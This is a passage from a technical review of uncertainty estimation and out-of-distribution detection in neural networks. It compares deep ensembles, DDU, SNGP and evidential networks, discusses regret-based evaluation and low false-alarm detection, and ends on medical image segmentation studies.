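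Abe and colleagues also concluded that ensemble members should not count as true posterior samples. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues for a Bayesian interpretation, in which an ensemble averages exactly over a posterior. The argument relies on empirical Bayes, which fits the prior to the data instead of fixing it in advance. This changes how ensembles are interpreted but does not contradict the measurements. Even an exact posterior can flag unfamiliar inputs only if its predictions vary enough on them, and there is no obvious reason why a prior fitted to the training data would allow much variety there.

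### Measuring distance in the network's features

Another approach is to measure how far an input is from the training data. Comparing pixels works poorly, so researchers compare the features that the network computes before its last layer. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, the specialised detector that outperformed both HMC and the ensemble on house numbers used this approach.

Distances between features are only useful if the network keeps unlike inputs apart. A classifier of cats and dogs needs to keep only the information that distinguishes the two, so it may give a lorry the same features as a cat. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, call this feature collapse. To prevent it, they require distances between features to stay within constant factors of distances between inputs:

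$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2) .$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in an input from having large effects. A ResNet can satisfy both because each of its blocks adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If it ensures that $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, with $c$ below 1, the whole block multiplies them by between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output. If $c$ is above 1, this lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

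The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with a different last layer.

1. Apply spectral normalisation to the residual blocks during training.
2. Replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives each class score a mean and a variance. The variance is larger for features far from those of the training images.
3. For a new input, draw many sets of class scores from this distribution and apply the softmax to each.
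4. Average the results to get the prediction, and use their spread as the epistemic estimate.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) leaves the last layer alone and estimates density afterwards.

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training images through it once and store their features.
3. For each class, compute the mean and covariance of the features. These define one normal distribution per class.
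4. For a new input, add up the densities of its features under all the classes, weighted by how common each class is. A low total means that the input is unfamiliar.
5. If the total is high, use the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric estimate.

An example with a single feature shows why the density can detect unfamiliar images that the softmax misses. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the feature has a mean of 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

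| Feature | Probability of "dog" | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a typical dog) | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 2 (halfway between) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 8 (far beyond the dogs) | almost 1 | 0.00007 |

The classifier is most confident about the last input, for which the density is about 3,000 times lower than for a typical dog.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with added ambiguous digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but for clothing it could be low, high or in between, depending on the network. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. In two older designs without residual blocks or spectral normalisation, the densities overlapped, as expected from feature collapse.

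In the original experiments, DDU outperformed SNGP and matched deep ensembles on several pairs of data sets, including one based on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues reproduced only some of these results.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
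| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU used one network and did about as well as the ensemble of ten. On ImageNet, DDU did worse than the ensemble on far OOD images, and much worse than even a single ordinary network on near OOD images. SNGP did worse than the single network on all four measures.

Hofman and colleagues don't explain the poor ImageNet results, but there are two plausible reasons. Their ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, so spectral normalisation may have come too late to undo any feature collapse. ImageNet also has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine a separate covariance matrix for each class over a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. For SNGP, Hofman and colleagues set the limit on each layer's stretching at 6, where the argument above no longer gives a lower bound.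 These details could make the methods look worse than they are, but someone who adapts a pretrained network would face the same choices.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates the uncertainty of its own probabilities with a single output. For each of $K$ classes, it produces a number $\alpha_k$ of at least 1, where a larger number means more evidence. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, where $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is $K/S$.

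With three classes, the values (1, 1, 1) mean no evidence, so the prediction is one third for each class and vacuity is 1. The values (34, 34, 34) give the same prediction but a vacuity of 0.03, because there is strong evidence that the classes are equally likely, as with a die known to be fair. In principle, vacuity distinguishes these two cases as an ensemble does through disagreement, but with far less computation.

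Evidential networks were among the worst detectors that Hofman and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, the standard version had an AUROC of 0.735 on near OOD images and 0.743 on far ones, below the single network on both. A variant called the posterior network was close to chance, with 0.547 and 0.564. On CIFAR-10, a third version had an AUROC of 0.22 on far OOD images, so it was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

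Hofman and colleagues see this as support for recent critiques, including *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022). As that title suggests, part of the problem lies in the training loss. With two classes, let $m$ be the predicted probability of one of them and $y$ the outcome. The standard evidential loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution:

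$$(y - m)^2 + \frac{m(1-m)}{S + 1} .$$

The first term is the ordinary Brier score. The second always falls as $S$ grows, however many examples the network has seen. Training on this loss alone therefore pushes $S$ up without limit, as if the network had unlimited evidence. Designers add a penalty to limit this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength. Hofman and colleagues used a strength of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Since the loss and the penalty both average over the training examples, duplicating every example leaves the reported uncertainty unchanged, as it does for dropout.

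The loss also doesn't constrain the network's outputs for inputs outside the training data, where the network extrapolates. In the standard version, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k} + 1$, where $z_k$ is the class score. In a ReLU network, if any class score keeps growing as an input moves away from the data, the evidence grows exponentially and vacuity falls to zero.

The posterior network guards against this by multiplying the number of training examples in each class by the density of the input's features under that class, so an input with unusual features gets almost no evidence. Its poor results must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is feature collapse, since the ImageNet version compressed each image to 16 features to represent 1,000 classes. The network did much better on CIFAR-10, where it used 6 features for 10 classes, but its AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.887 were still below the single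 network's.

### Performance at low false-alarm rates

In practice, a detector needs a threshold that raises few false alarms. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, argue that users reject systems that wrongly flag more than about 1% of familiar inputs. They call this share the false positive rate, treating "unfamiliar" as the positive class, which is the reverse of the convention in FPR@95. They therefore measured only the area under the part of the ROC curve below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that scores $s$ on this scale catches roughly $2s - 1$ of the unfamiliar images, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%.

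The table compares three detectors. The first uses the highest softmax probability. The second uses the disagreement among five networks with dropout left on, and the third uses the disagreement among five networks with dropout off.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Dropout ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Digits | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
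| Clothing | Digits | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The dropout ensemble trained on digits detected only about a quarter of the clothing images and 6% of the random noise. When trained on clothing, it detected about 94% of the digits, so results for one pair of data sets are a poor guide to results for another, even the same pair in reverse. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, with photographs from another collection as the unfamiliar images, the dropout ensemble scored 0.53.

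The deep ensemble did poorly throughout, but Everett and colleagues trained its networks in an atypical way, on adversarially altered images as well as ordinary ones and for only ten epochs. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that a low false-alarm rate is hard to achieve than that dropout ensembles outperform plain ones.

The proposed remedy is to alter training images slightly in the direction that most reduces disagreement among the networks, then train the networks so that disagreement rises with the size of the alteration. This raised the score for digits against clothing from 0.62 to 0.92, and for digits against noise from 0.53 to 1.00. However, it lowered the score for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.75 to 0.68 and reduced classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet subset.

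When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a hospital's classifier receives 10,000 familiar scans and 10 unfamiliar ones. The table shows the results expected from two detectors, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.95, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The first AUROC is close to the deep ensemble's on ImageNet's far OOD images, and the second is close to the credal wrapper's on CIFAR-10's far OOD images.

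| AUROC | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Unfamiliar scans caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 5% | 500 | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| 0.82 | 1% | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.82 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 500 | 7.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 100 | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.2 | 18% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the better detector misses half of the unfamiliar scans, and more than 90% of its alarms are false. In a benchmark where half of the images are unfamiliar, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

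Even if a detector caught all ten unfamiliar scans at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 of its 110 alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed scan could do and how quickly a specialist can dismiss a false alarm. A stricter threshold is harder to set because the hospital needs several thousand familiar scans to find the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. In a sample of 1,000, only about one scan would be above it.

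## Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs tests epistemic uncertainty

Researchers use benchmarks of unfamiliar images both to choose detectors and to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Two papers challenge this practice with claims that don't depend on each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's outputs are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting such inputs is the wrong way to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

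### Which label fits, and where the input came from

A classifier of cats and dogs learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. Its uncertainty is about which of the two labels fits an input, not whether the input came from the training distribution. Training doesn't require the network to learn features that would distinguish inputs from outside that distribution. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

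Uncertainty about the label can be high even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a monitor, but have only one correct label in the data set. A good classifier divides its probability between the possible labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the 1,000 that the networks had learned. The AUROC was only about 0.6. Better calibration would not have solved the problem, because the uncertainty on the familiar photographs was justified.

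Doubt about the label can also be low when the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues computed FPR@95 for 14 image models on three unfamiliar sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). With the highest softmax probability as the score, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images were mistaken for familiar ones. Three other scores computed from the class outputs also averaged over 60%. Even the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, mistook between 33% and 48% of the Textures images for familiar ones, depending on the score. On the "striped" class of Textures, every score they tried performed close to chance.

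These figures show that label uncertainty and novelty differ, but not that they are unrelated, since the same kind of score ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones well over half of the time on most benchmarks. In one of the examples, Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On SNLI, a similar data set built from image captions, its FPR@95 was at least 95% for all four scores, which is no better than random scores would give. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and a model that generalises well should be about as confident on SNLI as on its own test data, so the high FPR@95 may not be a fault.

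Detectors that measure distances between features have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. To test how well the features of larger models separate familiar from unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on both kinds of image, which a real detector could not do. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest vision transformer. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

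Existing detectors did much worse than this linear classifier because they were designed without information about which features to use. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given unfamiliar set from the familiar data raised the AUROC of the distance-based detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who builds a detector before seeing any unfamiliar inputs therefore has to guess which features will be useful.

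### Would perfect epistemic uncertainty be enough?

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their argument answers a possible defence of ensembles, that the desk photograph raises only aleatoric uncertainty, which disagreement among networks leaves out. If a Bayesian classifier were trained on unlimited images of cats and dogs, its posterior would shrink to a single set of weights, and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero on every input. The classifier could not use that uncertainty to detect an image of a lorry.

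They demonstrated the effect by fitting a Bayesian linear layer to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The layer classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and a Laplace approximation estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As the number of training images grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single set of weights. Similarly, in the horse example, data on more cats and dogs made the classifier more certain about an animal absent from its training data.

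The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter. This is plausible for a linear layer on fixed features, but Young's red and blue coins show that it need not hold in general. A million tosses of the red coin leave us as uncertain about the blue one as before. Likewise, training a sufficiently flexible network on more cats might never remove its uncertainty about lorries. Li and colleagues have little evidence on whether this happens in trained ensembles. Most of their tests use single networks, and in the last-layer experiment they scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction rather than by disagreement among the individual predictions. Fellaji and Pennerath did use disagreement, and found that detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data but failed for large networks trained on little, the opposite of what the limiting case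 would suggest.

The limiting case shows only that an input's novelty and epistemic uncertainty about its label are different quantities, since one can vanish while the other remains. A particular ensemble's disagreement may still be useful as a warning.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

If familiar data alone don't teach a network what is unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to add unfamiliar data. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give all $K$ classes equal probability on a set of outliers. The training loss is

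$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[-\log f_y(x)]}_{\text{familiar inputs}} \;+\; \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log f_k(x')\Bigr]}_{\text{outliers}} ,$$

where $f_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the image sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 itself. It fell further under covariate shift, by more than 10% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other collections of photographs of the same classes. Training a network to make uncertain predictions on everything outside its training set also makes its predictions less certain when a familiar class looks different, such as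 a cat photographed with a different camera.

Hein and colleagues reported similar accuracy after training a network to be uncertain on noise images, but they measured it on the original task, and noise doesn't look like real photographs. A network may well learn more about novelty from outliers that look more like the familiar data, but lose more robustness.

A network can instead have an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The method works when the builder can foresee what will turn up. A factory that sorts bottles from cans may know what else falls onto the conveyor belt, but Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example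 where the unexpected inputs differ each time.

### The best possible novelty score

The ideal detector can be written down. Let $p_{\text{fam}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{unf}}(x)$ be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the detector that catches the most unfamiliar inputs at any given false-alarm rate ranks inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{unf}}(x)}{p_{\text{fam}}(x)} .$$

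Ranking by this ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC and the lowest possible FPR@95.

Knowing the density of familiar inputs is not enough to build the best detector of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best detector flags large values of $x$, and its AUROC is 0.92. A detector that flags inputs with low familiar density treats −2 and 2 alike, although the ratio is 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A density model centred far to the left would fit the familiar data badly but rank the inputs by $x$, and so reach 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real images, where making a density model of ImageNet features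 less accurate steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

The ratio does not include labels, so swapping the names of two classes or replacing clear labels with random ones would leave every input's novelty score unchanged. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty, however, concerns the predicted labels. Paplhám and colleagues equate epistemic uncertainty with regret, the avoidable part of a model's expected error.

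### Disagreement as a forecast of regret

Under log loss, a forecast $q$ for an input whose true class probabilities are $p$ has a regret of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c} ,$$

which is zero only if $q = p$. The disagreement among $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar p$ is

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) .$$

Disagreement is thus the average regret of the averaged prediction if each member's prediction is equally likely to be the truth. For the three networks that gave class A probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a regret of 0.92 bits if the true probability is 0.99 or 0.01, and none if it is 0.5. The average is 0.61 bits, which is the disagreement in the earlier table. Under squared error, the average regret is the variance of the members' predictions.

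Regret and total error can rank inputs in opposite orders. Paplhám and colleagues compare two images. In the first, people are evenly split between "cat" and "dog", and so is the classifier. Its expected log loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), all of it unavoidable. The second is clearly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. Its expected loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. A system designed to avoid errors should abstain on the first image before the second, while a search for inputs where a better model would help should rank the second image higher.

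The amount of regret also depends on the loss. If "cat" has a true probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score summed over both classes. The regret is zero if the loss depends only on which class the model picks, because the model still picks the more probable one.

To show how far the ideal scores can diverge, Paplhám and colleagues built a fully known regression problem with one input. The true curve oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and is smooth with a lot of noise on the right, with almost no training data in between. For each task, they selected the 20% of inputs with the highest ideal scores. The inputs selected for total error were in the noisy region, those for regret were where the fitted curve was wrong, and those for novelty were in the region with almost no data. About a quarter of the inputs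 selected for either total error or regret were selected for both, while the selections for total error and novelty had almost no overlap. All of these scores were exact, so the differences cannot come from poor estimation.

### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Measuring regret on real inputs requires their true class probabilities. The paired-label test needs only two labels per input, but it gives only an average over many inputs. To check how an uncertainty estimate ranks individual images, Paplhám and colleagues used data sets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the share of people who gave each label as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC contains eight sets of real images, with subjects such as plankton, tree species and farm animals. APPA-REAL has photographs of faces, with several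 guesses of each person's age.

Fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, went through the same steps.

1. Train the networks and compute an epistemic estimate for every test image.
2. Let the model abstain on a growing share of the images, starting with those that have the highest estimates.
3. Average the true regret of the remaining images over all shares, and rescale so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random order scores 1.
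4. Use the same estimates to separate the test images from unfamiliar ones, and compute AUROC.
5. Compare the two rankings of the methods.

For CIFAR-10H, the unfamiliar images came from the same data sets as in Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark. For APPA-REAL, the near OOD images were faces of dolls, drawings and animals, which have no human age to guess. For each DCIC set, the unfamiliar images came from the other DCIC sets.

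The table gives the rank correlation between ranking the methods by regret and ranking them by each of the other tests. The last column compares the regret rankings from different random seeds. The DCIC row gives medians over the sets on which the regret ranking was stable.

| Data | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction | Two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
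| DCIC | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, how well a method ranked at detecting unfamiliar images barely predicted how well it ranked at identifying its own regret. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain this, because the regret ranking hardly changed between seeds, and the near and far OOD rankings agreed at 0.92. On APPA-REAL, the detection and regret rankings agreed moderately well.

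The ranks of individual methods on CIFAR-10H show where the tests part. Lower is better, and 14 is last.

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Dropout (rate 0.5) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

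The evidential network ranks first after the rescaling in step 3, but before rescaling it had the most remaining regret of all fourteen methods, about six times as much as the deep ensemble, which had the third least. Rescaling removes differences in how much regret the methods have, so a model can score well by ordering its own errors correctly, however large they are. An evaluator who chose a method by the rescaled measure alone would get a worse predictor that is better at ordering its mistakes.

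The choice of loss matters about as much as the choice of test. The evidential network fell from first to thirteenth when the Brier score replaced log loss. Across all methods, agreement between regret rankings under different losses was only 0.25 to 0.44. The near OOD ranking agreed more closely with the ranking by regret in classification errors (0.53) than either of the other regret rankings did. Log loss is therefore the least favourable comparison for novelty detection, which has no single regret ranking to match.

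Fourteen methods are also a small sample. A rank correlation across fourteen pairs has to exceed about 0.54 to differ significantly from zero, so 0.18 is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The results refute the assumption that the two tests are interchangeable, but they give only an imprecise estimate of how closely the tests agree.

Selective prediction agreed with regret almost perfectly on CIFAR-10H. Most CIFAR-10 images are clear, so 69% of the networks' expected error there was regret, and ranking inputs by total error or by regret gave nearly the same order. This agreement is useful because selective prediction needs only one label per image, but it depends on the data and the model. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the DCIC networks on the full spread of human answers instead of one label per image, the median share of regret fell from 59% to 37%. On one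 of the tree data sets, the correlation between the two rankings then dropped to 0.25.

Active learning is a worse substitute. Since DCIC and APPA-REAL have repeated labels for the training images too, Paplhám and colleagues could use the true regret to choose which images to label next. On DCIC, this did about as well as random choice, or worse. On APPA-REAL, it beat random choice. On both datasets, simpler scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better. A label is valuable if it improves predictions on many other inputs. An odd photograph that resembles no other may have high regret, but labelling it helps with that photograph alone. Even a perfect epistemic estimate can therefore do poorly at choosing which images to label, which may partly explain why disagreement did so badly at this task in Hofman and colleagues' experiments.

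### Do the two estimates measure one thing?

A method isn't a good test subject for either task if its epistemic estimate merely restates its aleatoric estimate. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh concluded in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) that this is usually the case. They computed both parts of the entropy formula, average member entropy and disagreement, for twelve methods on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They inferred that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty.

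Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may also be correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable error and the networks' regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, since networks tend to go wrong on images that people also find ambiguous. Accurate estimates of the two would therefore be highly correlated too. The deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.77 on these images, lower than the 0.87 between the true quantities.

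Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection for ImageNet. They reasoned that some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data. They estimated it at 0.45 or less by comparing the spread of human labels with the networks' epistemic estimates. That figure relies on the estimates in dispute, and errors in them could make the true correlation look lower than it is. Still, the 0.87 correlation was found on CIFAR-10H and cannot be assumed to hold for ImageNet. With networks trained on the full spread of answers, the true correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 on the DCIC sets. On APPA-REAL it was about 0.1. A high correlation between the estimates would therefore be suspicious on these datasets.

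A more direct test is whether having both estimates helps with a decision. Suppose a system must limit both its errors and its regret on the inputs it answers. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to abstain when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\, E(x)$$

exceeds a threshold, where $A$ is the unavoidable error, $E$ is the regret, and $\lambda$ lies between ½ and 1. At ½, the rule uses total error, and at 1 it uses regret alone. A method that separates the two parts well should therefore gain from weighting them differently for different requirements.

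Current methods gained little from combining their two estimates. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best rules, on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). On CIFAR-10H, the best weighted combination reduced this shortfall by a median of only 6% compared with a method's best single estimate, but a single score is nearly enough on such data. The results are more informative for a set of pig photographs and one of the tree sets, where total error and regret clearly differed. The median reductions there were 4% and 9%, leaving shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. The correlation was weak evidence for the conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues, but this better test also supports it.

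Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using two separate tools instead of splitting one uncertainty estimate into parts. They paired a detector based on feature distances with the entropy of an ordinary network, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance score was the best of 18 methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs and carried no information about human disagreement. However, it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and it was no longer the best when the severity was one level higher. A low correlation is also easy to achieve, since a random score would have a low correlation with entropy too.

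Their benchmark provides independent evidence that the tests give different results. Across methods and ways of scoring, performance at detecting corrupted photographs correlated only weakly (between −0.27 and 0.24) with every other measure they took, including accuracy, calibration error and the ability to identify wrong answers.

### Why detection still matters

All the regret measurements above come from familiar images, because people can correctly label only those. If all five networks in an ensemble assign "pneumonia" a probability of 0.99 for an animal's X-ray, their agreement amounts to a forecast of almost no regret. Repeated labels can't check this forecast, since no doctor would choose any of the diagnoses on the list. Users of the classifier need to know about this problem, and a benchmark with new classes is the only test discussed here that would expose it.

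Li and colleagues could answer that the output is conditional, meaning that the class is pneumonia if the image belongs to one of the listed classes. That may be entirely correct, and it is a fair defence of the networks. But it does not justify a system that presents the 0.99 to a doctor, because nobody has checked that the image belongs to a listed class. A system that gives a confident answer on an input it cannot classify has failed, whatever researchers call the missing quantity.

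A failure on such a test is easier to interpret than a pass. If models trained to tell cats from dogs confidently agree on how to label a lorry, disagreement cannot serve as the only safeguard. If they disagree strongly, or the lorry has a low feature density, the cause may be the background, the image format or another difference unrelated to what the models have learned about cats and dogs.

The choice of unfamiliar inputs also matters. In a benchmark of corrupted images, a detector scores higher for flagging a recognisable cat in fog, although a correct answer would have been the best outcome. For covariate shifts like this, a more useful test is whether uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet it did so almost as well at the highest level of corruption as on clean images, even though accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10,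 the separation worsened as accuracy fell.

For a system that will meet familiar inputs and new classes together, one test can cover both. Let $u(x)$ be the probability that an input like $x$ belongs to a new class, and $T(x)$ the error rate on familiar inputs like it. If every answer to a new class counts as wrong, the chance that an answer is wrong is

$$u(x) + \bigl(1 - u(x)\bigr)\,T(x) .$$

An ambiguous desk photograph with $u = 0.01$ and $T = 0.4$ has a risk of 0.41. Suppose the network confidently classifies a second input as a dog, but the input has an even chance of being a lorry. With $u = 0.5$ and $T = 0.02$, its risk is 0.51. The system should abstain on the second input first, although ranking by label uncertainty alone would put it last. Evaluators can run this test by mixing new classes into the familiar data at the rate they expect in use, and measuring the error on answered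 inputs at each rate of abstention. The result depends on how common the new classes are.

### Matching the test to the decision

| Decision | What the score should rank | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong | Total expected error | Selective prediction on familiar data, with one label per input |
| Pass an input on when a better model or an expert would do better | Regret | Remaining regret at each rate of abstention, on data with repeated labels and under the loss that matters in use |
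| Flag an input that belongs to no known class | Ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density | Share of new-class inputs caught at a tolerable false-alarm rate, using classes like those expected in use |
| Abstain in a mixed stream of familiar inputs and new classes | Chance that any answer would be wrong | Selective prediction with new classes mixed in at a realistic rate, counting every answer to them as an error |
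| Keep answering when the inputs look different but the labels stay valid | Total expected error under the shift | Accuracy, calibration and selective prediction on labelled data from the new source |
| Choose which inputs to label | Expected fall in error over all inputs after retraining | Accuracy of retrained models for each number of labels, compared with random choice |

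## Studies in medicine, physical simulation and reinforcement learning

In applied work, an uncertainty estimate often has to cover more than a single label. A medical network may classify every pixel of a scan, and an engineering network may predict the air pressure at every point on a car. Unfamiliar inputs, such as images from another camera or a car with a different rear end, also differ less obviously from the training data than a lorry differs from cats and dogs.

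### Medical images

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as "tumour" or "background", to every pixel of an image. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on CT images of lung nodules, MRI images of throat tumours, and photographs of the retina. Four or five specialists had outlined the structures in each image, and the variation between their outlines served as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty.

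The study combined four models of aleatoric uncertainty with five treatments of epistemic uncertainty. The five treatments were an ensemble of five networks, dropout at a rate of 0.2, two versions of SWAG, and no epistemic component. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network takes on late in training, then draws new networks from that distribution. One of the 20 combinations was impossible, which left 19.

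In every model with an epistemic component, disagreement averaged less than 0.2 times the average member entropy, and so less than a sixth of total entropy, even on unfamiliar images. Its share was smallest for dropout and the simpler version of SWAG, and larger for ensembles and full SWAG. Christensen and colleagues connect the low disagreement with the shrinking disagreement that Kirsch and others found in large networks.

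Nobody knows how much disagreement would have been right for these images, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the estimates were too small. But when total entropy is almost entirely aleatoric, adding the epistemic part can do little to improve it. Christensen and colleagues multiplied disagreement by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part, but this didn't help.

Ensembles nevertheless did best in most of the tests. The table gives the average rank among the 19 combinations (1 is best) over three tasks: detecting unfamiliar images, matching the specialists' disagreement, and calibration. All three rows are for ordinary softmax networks.

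| Method | Lung CT | Throat MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| SWAG | 9.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

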